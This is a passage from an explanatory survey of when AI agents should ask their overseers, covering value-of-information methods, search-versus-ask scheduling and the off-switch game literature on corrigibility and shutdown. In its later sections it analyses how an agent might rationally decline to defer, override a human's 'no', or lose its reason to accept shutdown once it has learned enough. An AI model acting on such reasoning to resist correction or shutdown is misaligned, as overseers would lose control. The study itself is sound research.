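| 0.10 | Confidence threshold of 0.5 | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

The paper's results imply that each score is the total from ten animal games and one diagnosis, with a maximum of 20 before costs.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned rival in 18 of 20 conditions. The size of the advantage is less certain, because an appendix gives different figures for the same model and tasks, with a score of 4.05 at a cost of 0.05, against 3.79 for the best rival. With GPT-4.1 at a cost of 0.01, the method scored 14.14 on these tasks, well above the best confidence threshold (11.49) but slightly below a fixed schedule of 20 questions per animal and 10 per diagnosis (14.40).

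### What the losses at high cost suggest

The loss at a cost of 0.10 is not very surprising, because the rival's threshold was the best of several the researchers tried at that cost. The loss at 0.20 is more troubling, because an agent that asks only when the expected gain exceeds the cost should do at least as well on average as one that never asks. Similarly, in the shopping task with GPT-4.1, never asking scored 0.54 at a cost of 0.05 and the method scored 0.52.

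Dong and colleagues don't investigate the cause, but the most likely explanation is that the models overestimated what they would gain from asking.

Before the first question in the animal game, a guess is right 1% of the time if all 100 animals are equally likely. A perfect yes-or-no question leaves 50 animals, raising that to 2%. An agent that looks only one step ahead would correctly calculate that the question is worth 0.01. If each question carried a penalty of 0.05, the agent would never ask one, even though seven well-chosen questions would identify the animal for a total penalty of 0.35.

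The method did produce questions, and in one game shown in the paper, the estimated value near the start was 0.26. An estimate that high requires the model either to assign far too high a probability to some animal or to predict that its confidence will rise whatever the user replies. The second error is possible because the program gets the new belief by prompting the model for its probabilities again, rather than calculating it from the old belief. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' version of the proof that free information cannot hurt requires the agent's possible future beliefs to average out to its present one, and the prompting doesn't ensure this.

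In the example with two illnesses, suppose the model considers an irrelevant question and reports 70% confidence in illness A after either answer. The question then appears to raise the agent's payoff from 6 to 7, although it is worth nothing.

If this is right, two errors partly cancelled out when the penalty per question was small. Looking only one step ahead makes an agent ask too little, and overestimating the gain makes it ask too much. At a penalty of 0.20 per question, the penalties for identifying an animal would exceed the reward of 1, so the agent should guess. In the diagnoses, on the appendix's figures, about seven questions brought accuracy to 50%, which would be worth about 3.6 even after subtracting the penalties. An agent that asked only in the diagnoses should have scored well above zero, so this one probably lost its points by asking about animals.

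The method also depends on how accurate the beliefs are to begin with. Dong and colleagues found the models reasonably well calibrated on animals but less so on diagnoses.

### Why a confidence threshold is not enough

As the example of the folder with a backup showed, an agent that asks whenever its confidence is below a fixed level ignores the stakes. The agent should delete without asking when its probability of being wrong is below c/L, the cost of asking divided by the loss from a mistake. A fixed confidence level is therefore correct for only one value of c/L. For example, 95% is correct when asking costs 1 and a mistake loses 20. If asking still costs 1, an agent using that level will ask too often when a mistake loses 5 and too rarely when a mistake loses 100.

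Dong and colleagues give two dialogues in which a rule that stops asking at 90% confidence asks too many questions in one and too few in the other. Each question cost 0.05. In the animal game, their value-of-information method stopped after eight questions, at 55% confidence, and correctly guessed an alpaca. The threshold rule took 17 questions to reach the same guess, and the nine extra questions used up almost half the reward. In the diagnosis, the threshold rule stopped after nine questions and wrongly concluded that the patient had irritable bowel syndrome, while the value-of-information method asked 13 and correctly diagnosed constipation. These are two selected dialogues, but the table of scores also shows the weakness of a fixed threshold, since the best threshold was 90% when a question cost 0.01 and 50% when it cost 0.10.

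Confidence is also a poor guide to whether asking would help. If an agent is unsure about something the user doesn't know either, a threshold rule would make it keep asking. For agents that call software tools, *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (2026) separates uncertainty about what the user specified from uncertainty in the model's own predictions. A user can usually resolve only the first kind.

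Utilities, like thresholds, have to be chosen. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but they had to choose the rewards of 1 and 10 and the penalty for each question. Horvitz lets users of LookOut set either the utilities or the thresholds, and points out that a threshold implies a set of utilities. For a program that makes one kind of decision in steady conditions, setting the threshold directly is probably easier. An agent whose tasks range from deleting files to booking flights needs a method that adjusts to the stakes.

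Developers can describe the burden of interrupting a user in words instead of assigning it a number. *LHAW* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user on 300 tasks with missing information. One described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, and another described someone who was working on other things but available. Each question improved performance more when the description implied that the user's time was more valuable. This is evidence that a model can take account of the burden on the user without an explicit calculation, but it does not show that the model asks the right number of questions.

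### When the user can correct a mistake

The value of a question also depends on what would happen if the agent didn't ask. If the user will see the result and can easily correct it, acting provides information too. REVOIR, a method by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, accounts for this. It values acting as the immediate reward the agent expects, plus the reward it expects after a possible correction, minus the burden on the user of making that correction.

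Tests of REVOIR used ambiguous questions, with one language model playing the user and another scoring the answers from 0 to 1. The tests compared REVOIR with a version that valued questions by how much uncertainty they would remove, and with a rule of asking until the remaining uncertainty fell below a threshold.

In tests with the small model Llama-3.1-8B where the agent's first answer was final, REVOIR's best score was 0.553, with an average of 5.6 questions. The version that chose questions to remove uncertainty asked up to nine and never scored above 0.540. The threshold rule scored 0.522 with 3.9 questions. These differences are small, but there was little room for improvement, since answering without any questions scored 0.495 and an agent that had seen the correct answer and restated it in its own words scored 0.619.

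When the user could correct the agent, REVOIR scored 0.57 with a total of only 3.6 questions and corrections. The version that valued removing uncertainty scored 0.58 but used 6.9. The threshold rule used 12 and still scored below REVOIR. REVOIR was the only method tested whose total fell when corrections became available.

Its advantage was larger on simulated household tasks, like making breakfast for a user with unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to draw on. An agent that the benchmark's creators had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked, by about six percentage points. These users were simulated too, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say testing with real people is an important next step.

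### Searching, working and asking

An agent can often find a missing fact without asking the overseer, as it does in the deletion example by checking the access logs. It may also have other parts of the task to work on. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies agents that can search, work or ask, first with a single agent and then with several agents sharing one human.

Their running example is an agent that buys supplies for a manager. It needs to know the longest acceptable delivery time, which the manager hasn't stated but which may appear in the records of earlier orders. Let p be the probability that the records contain it, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

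q(k) = pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

The numerator is the probability that the fact is in the records, k searches miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that k searches fail, either because the fact isn't there or because they missed it. If the fact has a 60% chance of being in the records (p = 0.6) and each search has a 50% chance of finding it when it is there (α = 0.5), the first search has a 30% chance of success. After three failures, the next search has about an 8% chance, because the fact is probably not in the records.

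Wang and colleagues divide time into periods. In each period, the human is available with probability a and can answer at most one question. They split the cost of asking into a question fee, κ, for interrupting the human, and an answer fee, η, for the time the human takes to reply. Each search costs c, and each period of delay costs w. The agent can keep searching after it asks, and if it finds the answer before the human replies, it withdraws the question and avoids the answer fee.

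For an agent with no other work to do, Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. The agent searches until it reaches the first threshold, then asks. While it waits for the human, it keeps searching until it reaches the second. An agent that has already asked should search again as long as

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c

A successful search saves the answer fee and an average wait of 1/a periods. The question fee doesn't appear because the agent has already incurred it. Before asking, though, a successful search saves the question fee too, so a higher fee justifies more searching. In the paper's example, p and α are as above, a is 0.5, w and η are 1, and c is 0.1:

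| Failed searches so far | Chance that the next one succeeds | Highest question fee at which the agent should ask now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.60 |
| 1 | 21% | 3.06 |
| 2 | 14% | 5.96 |
| 3 | 8% | 11.72 |
| 4 | 4% | 23.00 |
| 5 | 2% | 46.13 |
| 6 | 1% | 93.07 |

The agent should ask at once if the question fee is 1.5, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. Each cutoff in the table is the extra cost of searching once more before asking, divided by the chance that the search makes the question unnecessary. The 0.83 in the deletion example came from the same kind of division.

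Once an agent has asked a human, it should stop searching after five failures, whatever the fee for asking was. With a low fee, the agent asks at once and searches while it waits. With a fee of 60, it still hasn't asked after five failures and makes a sixth search, which would not be worthwhile if it had already asked.

### Why having other work can make asking earlier better

Wang and colleagues prove that having other work can give an agent more reason to ask a human, even though the agent can make progress without an answer.

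In their example, a period of delay, a question and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. The records contain the missing fact with probability 0.5, and a single search settles whether they do. The average total costs, following the paper's formulas, are:

| | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

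If the agent has no other work, it should search first. If it has one period of work left, searching first adds 0.5 periods of expected delay, because half the time the search succeeds and the agent still has to do the work afterwards. If the search fails, the agent does the work while it waits for the human. Asking first adds only 0.25 periods. If the human is available, the agent works while the human answers, so the work adds delay only when the human is away and the agent's search succeeds, which has a probability of 0.25. The agent should therefore ask first, which raises the probability that the human has to answer from 0.5 to 0.75.

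The option to withdraw a question can have a similar effect. If the agent with work to do had to stop searching once it asked, asking first would cost 4 and searching first would cost 3.60, so it would search first. If it can keep searching and withdraw the question, asking first costs only 3.55. The agent's cost falls by 0.05, but the human answers more often. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions is a poor measure of how well an agent uses a person's time.

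These examples use narrow ranges of values, but in the model's settings where searches could be repeated, adding a unit of work increased the expected number of human answers in at least 88% of cases.

### Several agents sharing one person

One person may now supervise many agents. Wang and colleagues give the example of two coding agents working for the same user. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day for a sales report, and the other needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. While the user answers one agent, the other has to wait, so whether a question is worth asking depends partly on which other agents it would delay.

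A natural solution is to score each question by its urgency and the chance that the agent could find the answer itself, and have the human take the highest score first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal if it depends only on the task itself and on general facts such as the human's availability. Their proof uses three tasks:

| Task | Cost of each period of delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
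|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 75% |
| B | 1 | 10% |
| C | 0.5 | 0% |

The human is always available and answers one agent's question per period, while the other agents can search. If only A and B are waiting, the human should answer A first, because A is urgent and delaying B does little harm. The average total cost is 6.10 with A first and 6.135 with B first.

When C is also waiting, the human should answer B first, for a cost of 7.36 compared with 7.65 for starting with A. Starting with A will probably leave both B and C to answer, whereas starting with B leaves only C if A's agent finds its own answer in the meantime, as it probably will. A fixed score for each question can't give the right order in both cases, because A should rank above B when C is absent and below B when C is waiting.

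Adding a third task can reverse the order of the other two, but in practice this seldom matters. Among 3,942 random sets of three tasks, adding the third reversed the order of the other two in 2% and changed which question the human should answer first in 0.8%.

Calculating the best policy exactly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation built from pairs. They first calculate the lowest possible cost of each task if it had the human to itself, V_i, and of each pair of tasks sharing the human, V_ij. The difference is the price of sharing:

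Δ_ij = V_ij − V_i − V_j

Suppose a human is available half the time and two tasks can't proceed until the human answers a question about each. If each period of delay loses 4 units of value on the first task and 1 on the second, the human should answer the first task's question first. The second task then waits an extra two periods on average, so sharing the human loses an average of 2 units of value.

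The policy estimates the future cost of any set of tasks by adding a cost for each task and a cost for each pair of tasks. In each period, it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest sum of immediate and estimated future costs. It is optimal when at most two tasks still need an answer. When no search can succeed any more, the policy's cost is at most twice the optimum.

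In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it came much closer to the optimum than simpler rules did:

| Policy | Average excess over the lowest possible cost | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise policy | 0.07% | 1.87% |
| Same method, ignoring the price of sharing | 1.24% | 21.0% |
| Always ask, most urgent first | 30.9% | 236.2% |
| Search once, then ask | 43.1% | 138.3% |

Most of the gain comes from weighing searches against questions properly for each task. With so few tasks, accounting for the fact that they share one human adds only about 1% on average, but in larger simulations the pairwise policy's advantage over the version that ignores this grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48.

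Wang and colleagues also ran the policies with real language-model agents, using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Each agent had to choose the cheapest supplier that could deliver within a limit the manager had not stated. A search returned six documents, including drafts, outdated versions and requirements for other purchases. The right document was among them only if the search succeeded. A script played the manager. The agents made all 640 supplier choices correctly and never mistook a failed search for a successful one, so only the timing of searches and questions affected the costs.

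The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in all four settings, though it tied with two rivals in one of them. It helped most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and search costs were high, where it reduced the average cost by 11.2% compared with the version that ignores that agents share the manager. That version never searched, because a search wasn't worth its cost to the agent making it, while the pairwise policy searched 3.6 times per set of four tasks because a success also freed the manager for the other agents. Each setting had only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely, but the 11.2% average was close to the 9.4% that the model predicted.

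The policy needs estimates of how likely searches are to succeed and how often the human is available. Wang and colleagues used 144 sets of four tasks to test what happens when these estimates are wrong. The average excess cost rose from 0.10% to at most 0.74%, though the excess reached 10.3% in the worst single case. Underestimating the human's availability by 0.2 was the most harmful error. With that error, the version that ignores sharing did better, with an average excess of 0.53%. This is probably because the pairwise policy valued the human's time too highly and asked too little, whereas the other version normally asks too much, so the same error helped to correct it.

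In the model, the human's answers are always correct, a successful search always returns the right information, and the agent never acts on a guess. An agent that was 99% sure of the delivery limit would still have to search for it or ask, however burdensome asking would be. The model therefore covers the choice between searching and asking, but not the risk of acting on a mistaken belief.

Dong and colleagues do let their agent guess, but a wrong guess about the animal or the diagnosis earns nothing. Neither set of experiments includes a case like the deletion example, where a mistake loses ten times what a success gains.

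## Deferring because the agent is unsure what the human wants

An agent that values information treats the overseer as one source of answers among several. Stuart Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and their colleagues argue that the overseer is a special source if the agent's purpose is to satisfy the overseer's preferences and it is unsure exactly what they are. When the overseer says "stop", the agent learns that its plan was probably worse than it thought, so it has its own reason to let the overseer decide.

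Russell and Hadfield-Menell were originally concerned with shutdown. An agent with a fixed goal has some reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Earlier researchers had tried to make the agent indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its goal. Russell and Hadfield-Menell wanted an agent that would prefer to be shut down whenever the overseer had good grounds for it.

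### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a single decision. The agent is considering one action with utility U for the overseer. The overseer knows whether U is positive or negative but can't write down her preferences in full, so the agent has only a belief about U. It can act at once, propose the action and wait, or stop, which has utility 0. If it waits, the overseer either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

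| Agent's choice | Overseer would allow the action | Overseer would switch the agent off |
|---|---|---|
| Act | U | U |
| Propose and wait | U | 0 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 |

In the off-switch game, an agent that waits is asking the human for approval. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) points out that the game describes any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, with or without a physical switch.

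Suppose the overseer is rational, meaning that she allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, so it is at least as good as acting, which always yields U, and stopping, which always yields 0. If the agent thinks that U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both, even if the agent is 99% sure that the action is good.

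Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write the incentive to wait as the expected utility of waiting minus that of the best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

Here E is the average over the agent's belief, and π(U) is the probability that the overseer allows an action of utility U. With a rational overseer, Δ is the smaller of the average loss she prevents by refusing bad actions and the average gain she makes possible by allowing good ones. The proof closely resembles Good's argument that free information cannot hurt.

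The result depends on the overseer's decision being related to U. If she switched the agent off at random, waiting would be worth some fraction of the action's expected utility, and the agent could always do at least as well by acting or stopping. An agent therefore has no reason to wait for the overseer if it believes her decision is unrelated to U.

This reason to defer also depends on the agent being able to learn about its reward. In standard models of sequential decisions, an agent that is unsure of its reward can replace the possible rewards with their average without changing its behavior, but only if it can't learn more about the reward from what it observes. That condition fails here because the agent learns about the reward when the overseer says "no".

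### The hotel example

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A software assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It treats the booking's utility for her as equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60.

Booking at once has an expected utility of 10, the midpoint of the range. If the assistant asks first, Alice approves with probability 0.6, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average. She refuses with probability 0.4, which yields 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the incentive to defer is 18 − 10 = 8. This gain comes from avoiding the bookings Alice refuses, which would have lost 20 on average (0.4 × 20 = 8).

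This assumes that asking Alice doesn't lower the payoff. If a question lowers it by 8, asking and booking are equally good. If a question lowers it by more, for example by 10 because Alice is in a meeting, the assistant should book the hotel despite a 40% chance that she doesn't want it.

The incentive to ask shrinks as the agent becomes more confident. Neth also considers an assistant that expects a utility between −10 and 90, so it is 90% sure Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so the incentive is 0.5. In general, if the utility is uniform from −L to G and G is at least as large as L, the incentive is L²/(2(L + G)). Reducing the largest possible loss, L, from 40 to 10 while keeping the range 100 wide divides the incentive by 16.

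*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) examines three assumptions of the off-switch game: that the agent loses nothing by asking the human, that the human is rational, and that the game lasts one round. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which an agent tries to maximise a human's reward while working out what that reward is. "Corrigibility" is an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown. In a longer game, an agent that is switched off also loses its later chances to learn and act, which the original game leaves out.

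The overseer in the game also cannot correct an action after the agent takes it, whereas Alice could usually cancel the hotel booking.

### When the overseer makes mistakes

Real overseers sometimes refuse good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off-switch, because its task is clear and the toddler cannot judge its driving.

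They model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, by setting

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where a larger β means more errors. With β at 10, the overseer wrongly refuses an action worth 5 about 38% of the time, but one worth 60 only about 0.25% of the time.

If the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive to wait is

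Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

A correction is a decision by the overseer that overrides the agent's best guess. The last term is the loss the agent would expect if corrections came at random. This loss grows with how much the agent expects to gain from its preferred choice.

The term before it is what the agent gains because corrections are not random. π′ is the slope of π, or how much more likely the overseer is to allow an action when its utility rises slightly. The average slope is high if her approval follows U closely around the point where good actions turn bad. This average is multiplied by σ², so her judgment is worth more when the agent is less certain.

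Suppose the agent expects the hotel to be worth 10, and Alice misjudges its worth by a normally distributed error, approving whenever it seems positive to her. The formula then gives these incentives:

| Agent's uncertainty (σ) | Size of Alice's errors | Gain from informed corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Incentive to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 11.3 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| 30 | 60 | 5.3 | 4.4 | 0.9 |
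| 30 | 90 | 3.8 | 4.6 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.6 | 4.3 | −3.7 |

When Alice's errors have a standard deviation of 60, the less certain agent should ask her and the more certain one should book. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an agent completely certain of U has no reason to wait for anyone who might get the decision wrong.

Wängberg and colleagues drop the assumption of a normal distribution and allow any pattern of human error. Five numbers then settle the choice: the probability p that the action is good, its average gain G if it is good, its average loss L if it is bad, and the probabilities r₁ and r₂ that the overseer decides correctly about good and bad actions. Waiting beats acting when

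(1 − p) · r₂ · L > p · (1 − r₁) · G

The left side represents the losses that a correct "no" prevents, and the right side represents the gains that a mistaken "no" prevents. The agent waits only if waiting is also worth more than stopping.

In the deletion example, p is 0.9, G is 10 and L is 100. If the overseer decides correctly 90% of the time, whether the deletion is good or bad, leaving the decision to her is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 7.1 before subtracting the cost of asking. That is less than the 9 the agent would get with a perfect overseer, but more than the 0 from leaving the folder alone. If a backup reduces the loss to 5, her decision is worth 8.05, compared with 8.5 for deleting at once. The agent should then delete the folder even if asking is free, because she would refuse too many good deletions.

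Wängberg and colleagues describe an erring human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this counterintuitive in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. Their objection matters little for the inequality, which depends only on how often the human decides wrongly, but they offer a more natural model. In it, the human compares options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and confuses those she likes about equally. The agent fits a statistical model of her taste to these comparisons. They again find that the agent has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about her utility.

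### Why designers cannot simply add uncertainty

If uncertainty makes an agent defer, a designer could try to increase deference by making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues test this idea with a designer who is building an agent for an unknown customer. The designer knows how preferences vary across customers, and each customer will give the agent a noisy indication of her own. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by having it treat that indication as noisier than it is.

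The agent's incentive to wait rises as it becomes more uncertain, but the customer gets the most value from the arrangement when the agent is exactly as uncertain as the correct posterior, the belief an ideal reasoner would hold after hearing the indication. If the agent is more uncertain than that, it defers more often and becomes less helpful.

The loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. Suppose exactly one of ten hotels suits Alice and is worth 30 to her, while the others are worse than staying at home, which is worth 0. A remark of hers identifies the right hotel 80% of the time. An agent that gives the remark its proper weight proposes the hotel it points to, and the arrangement is worth 24 on average. An agent that is too uncertain to use the remark proposes a hotel at random and is right 10% of the time, so the arrangement is worth 3 on average. Both agents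 wait for Alice's approval, so she can reject a bad hotel, but rejecting it doesn't get her the right one.

According to the theory, an agent's uncertainty about what the human wants should be accurate. Overseers can't rely on this uncertainty to make the agent defer if the agent is overconfident, and it doesn't give designers an easy safety margin either.

### Agents that may not value an answer

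Neth argues that the case for deferring depends on assumptions that future agents may not satisfy. One is that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one may reject free information because the information could mislead it.

Suppose an action is equally likely to gain 40 or lose 100, and the overseer's answer is right 90% of the time. An ordinary agent should ask, then act only after a "yes". This plan gains 40 with probability 0.45 and loses 100 with probability 0.05, for an expected utility of 18 − 5 = 13.

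A risk-averse agent might instead start with the value of the worst outcome and add each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well. After hearing a "yes", it would value acting at −100 + 0.9² × 140 = 13.4 and go ahead. Because it knows this before asking, it would value the plan to ask and then act on a "yes" at −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.45² × 40 = −1.65. Doing nothing is worth 0, so it would rather not ask.

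Here the agent that doesn't ask also does nothing, which is a fairly harmless failure. If the outcome of doing nothing were uncertain and the outcome of acting were certain, the same reasoning could lead the agent to act without asking.

Neth gives two other reasons why an agent might not value learning. Its beliefs may be imprecise, or it may doubt that it will update them correctly. This doubt seems hard to avoid, because exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that understands it is a physical system should admit that its reasoning could go wrong. Neth notes that any such doubt, however small, makes refusing free information the best choice in some situation.

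Neth grants that it is reasonable to say designers should avoid decision rules with this flaw, but many people are themselves averse to risk and ambiguity and may want agents that share their attitude. Avoiding these rules also wouldn't remove an agent's doubts about its own updating. Those doubts probably matter little in practice when they are small and the stakes of the question are large, since Neth's point is that the guarantee fails in some cases, and it could still hold in almost all others.

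### Agents that may doubt the answer

In the other argument, Neth grants all the assumptions about learning. The assistant still expects the hotel to be worth between −10 and 90, but now there is a small probability ε that Alice's answer doesn't reflect her real preference. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself.

Alice wants the hotel with probability 0.9, and in that case a wrong answer loses 45 on average. If she doesn't want it, a correct answer avoids an average loss of 5. Asking is therefore better than booking only if 0.1 × (1 − ε) × 5 is larger than 0.9 × ε × 45, where ε is the probability of a wrong answer. This requires ε to be below about 1.2%. If ε is 2%, the expected value is 39.7 for asking and 40 for booking.

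This is consistent with the theorem that free information cannot hurt, because an agent that defers has to accept a "no", whereas an agent that only listens can still do as it likes. With ε at 2%, the assistant would still think after a "no" that there was about a 16% chance Alice wanted the hotel. Booking would still have an expected utility of about 2.8, because the assistant expects to gain much more if she wants the hotel than to lose if she doesn't. An assistant that didn't have to defer would therefore book anyway. Neth calls this "cold comfort".

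One reply is that an agent should sometimes overrule a human who is probably mistaken, as in the clear case of the toddler in the car. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this position, arguing that when people are not perfectly rational, an agent that infers what they want can serve them better than one that follows instructions literally (summarised in *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

Neth agrees that the agent acts rationally given its beliefs. But the off-switch game was supposed to help because nobody knows how to write down human preferences correctly. If deference depends on the agent's prior (the belief it starts with), designers have to specify that correctly instead, which is presumably just as hard. Neth borrows another of Russell's examples, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. An agent that was confident people would accept this, and slightly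 doubtful of their answers, might carry out the plan without asking.

However, the incentive to defer in Neth's example was only 0.5 before he introduced any errors, so a small error rate could remove it. In Russell's original version, with a range of −40 to 60, asking remains better until Alice's answers are wrong more than about 31% of the time. In the deletion example, an overseer who is right only 60% of the time is still worth consulting if asking is free. Neth's argument therefore refutes the guarantee, but the agent still has a strong incentive to defer wherever it sees a substantial risk of harm.

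The word "sees" matters because an agent that wrongly believes the worst case is −10 will do the calculation for −10, however wise Alice is. Neth concludes that strong assumptions about an agent make it possible to prove that the agent will defer, but may not describe real agents, while weaker assumptions describe more agents and prove less. He also notes that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. For these models, the theory describes good behaviour but gives no assurance that training will produce it.

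### When the agent knows things the overseer does not

In the original game, the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may do best if it sometimes doesn't defer, even when the overseer is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

In their "File Deletion Game", a human wants an agent to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The agent has obtained some code that is equally likely to be legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Only the agent knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

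| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one merely fails to delete anything.

Suppose the agent always waits for permission. On version 1.0, the human expects an average of (3 − 5)/2 = −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0, she expects (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so she agrees. The versions are equally likely, so the pair get 1 on average.

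The human and the agent do better if the agent runs legacy code at once and waits for permission only with modern code. The human still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The four equally likely cases yield 3, −1, 0 and 5, for an average of 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. The agent acts alone when a mistake would be minor and asks when a mistake could crash the computer. Because the agent asks only with modern code, the human can also infer from a request that the code is modern.

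Garber and colleagues prove that if either party knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision with no loss. In the original game that party is the human, who knows her own preferences and everything the agent knows. When each party knows something the other doesn't, giving the human more information can mean that the best agent asks her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best agent always waits for the human if she knows only the first digit of her version number. If she knows the full number, the best agent waits when it has one kind of code and runs the other kind immediately, which raises the average payoff from 1 to 4/3. Waiting with only one kind of code tells her which kind the agent has, and her extra knowledge is most useful when she knows that.

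Limited communication can have the same effect. In one family of examples, allowing the agent one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. But if the agent can tell the human everything it has observed, there is again a best strategy in which it always waits. In the first file game, the human would then run each kind of code only on the system it was written for, and the average would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2.

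Garber and colleagues give two reasons to care when an agent defers less, even if the result is better for the human. Understanding these incentives is useful whether or not shutdown would be a good thing. The payoffs in a model may also not capture everything the human cares about, so an agent that maximises them by acting alone may override preferences that the model left out. They acknowledge that their games last one round, with a rational human and no penalty for asking, and they leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

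Full communication looks like a feasible remedy for a language-model agent in small cases. In the file game, the agent would only need to ask, "This is legacy code; shall I run it?" This is less feasible after an agent has read ten thousand files on its own, because the overseer can't absorb all of that before answering. The agent then has to choose what to tell her, and its choice influences her decision.

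### When the agent has learned all it can

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn about the overseer's preferences only from her decision, which is another limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. Real agents can also learn from conversations, past choices and everything people have written. According to an objection called the *problem of fully updated deference*, an agent will have less and less reason to defer as it learns from these sources.

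Suppose an agent thinks three goals are equally likely to be what people really want. Pursuing the right one is worth 10 and pursuing a wrong one is worth 0. People know which is right, but they are less capable than the agent and would achieve only 6 without the agent's help. If the agent chose a goal now, it could expect 10/3, or about 3.3, so it should prefer to hand over to the people and get 6.

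The agent may instead be able to watch what people do, work out which goal is right and pursue it itself. Even if it identified the right goal only 90% of the time, this would be worth 9. The reason for deferring disappears once the agent has learned enough. An agent that foresees this also has less reason to accept shutdown today, because it expects to do better later if it keeps running.

Making the agent believe that it can't learn from human behaviour doesn't solve the problem. Such an agent would also learn nothing about the right goal from people's decision to switch it off, so it would lose its original reason for deferring. And if some uncertainty can never be resolved, the agent will act on the average of the remaining possibilities, much as if it had been given a fixed goal.

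A defender of the approach can reply that this is alarming only if the agent learns the wrong thing. Suppose people's real preferences are among the possibilities the agent takes seriously, and it concludes that shutdown would make things worse for them. If it is right, shutdown would be bad by their own standards. If it is wrong, it has made a mistake about the world, and more capable agents should make fewer of those. On this account, the real problems are that the agent's prior may exclude the truth and that developers under competitive pressure may not invest in keeping its beliefs well calibrated.

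This reply answers only part of the objection, because what the agent counts as a mistake depends on its prior. If an assistant assumes that Alice cares only about price and comfort, but she also avoids hotels that underpay their staff, her refusals will look like errors, and it will trust her judgment less with each one. Making the assistant more intelligent doesn't help if it never considers the right explanation.

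An intermediate view is that uncertainty about preferences is useful for a time but doesn't remove the underlying difficulty, because developers would still need a learning method that reaches the right answer given unlimited evidence. Many researchers want agents to accept correction because they doubt that anyone will find such a method soon. Uncertainty would also do little to prevent the gravest harms, since any agent that understands people at all will know that they don't want to be killed.

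How much this objection matters depends on how soon the agent runs out of things to learn. An agent planning for the next billion years would lose only a millionth of that time by spending a thousand years on a single question about human values. It should do so if the chance that the answer would double the value of everything that followed were more than about one in a million. An assistant in its first week with a new user, by contrast, has a lot left to learn. The objection seems correct about the long run but much weaker for agents like these. The more immediate danger is that an agent becomes confident long before it has learned enough.

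### Deference that does not depend on doubt

Some researchers would therefore not make deference depend on the agent's uncertainty. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Ryan Carey's reply to the off-switch game, favours systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For instance, it might be enough for one small, verified part of the program to work correctly, even if the agent's prior contains errors.

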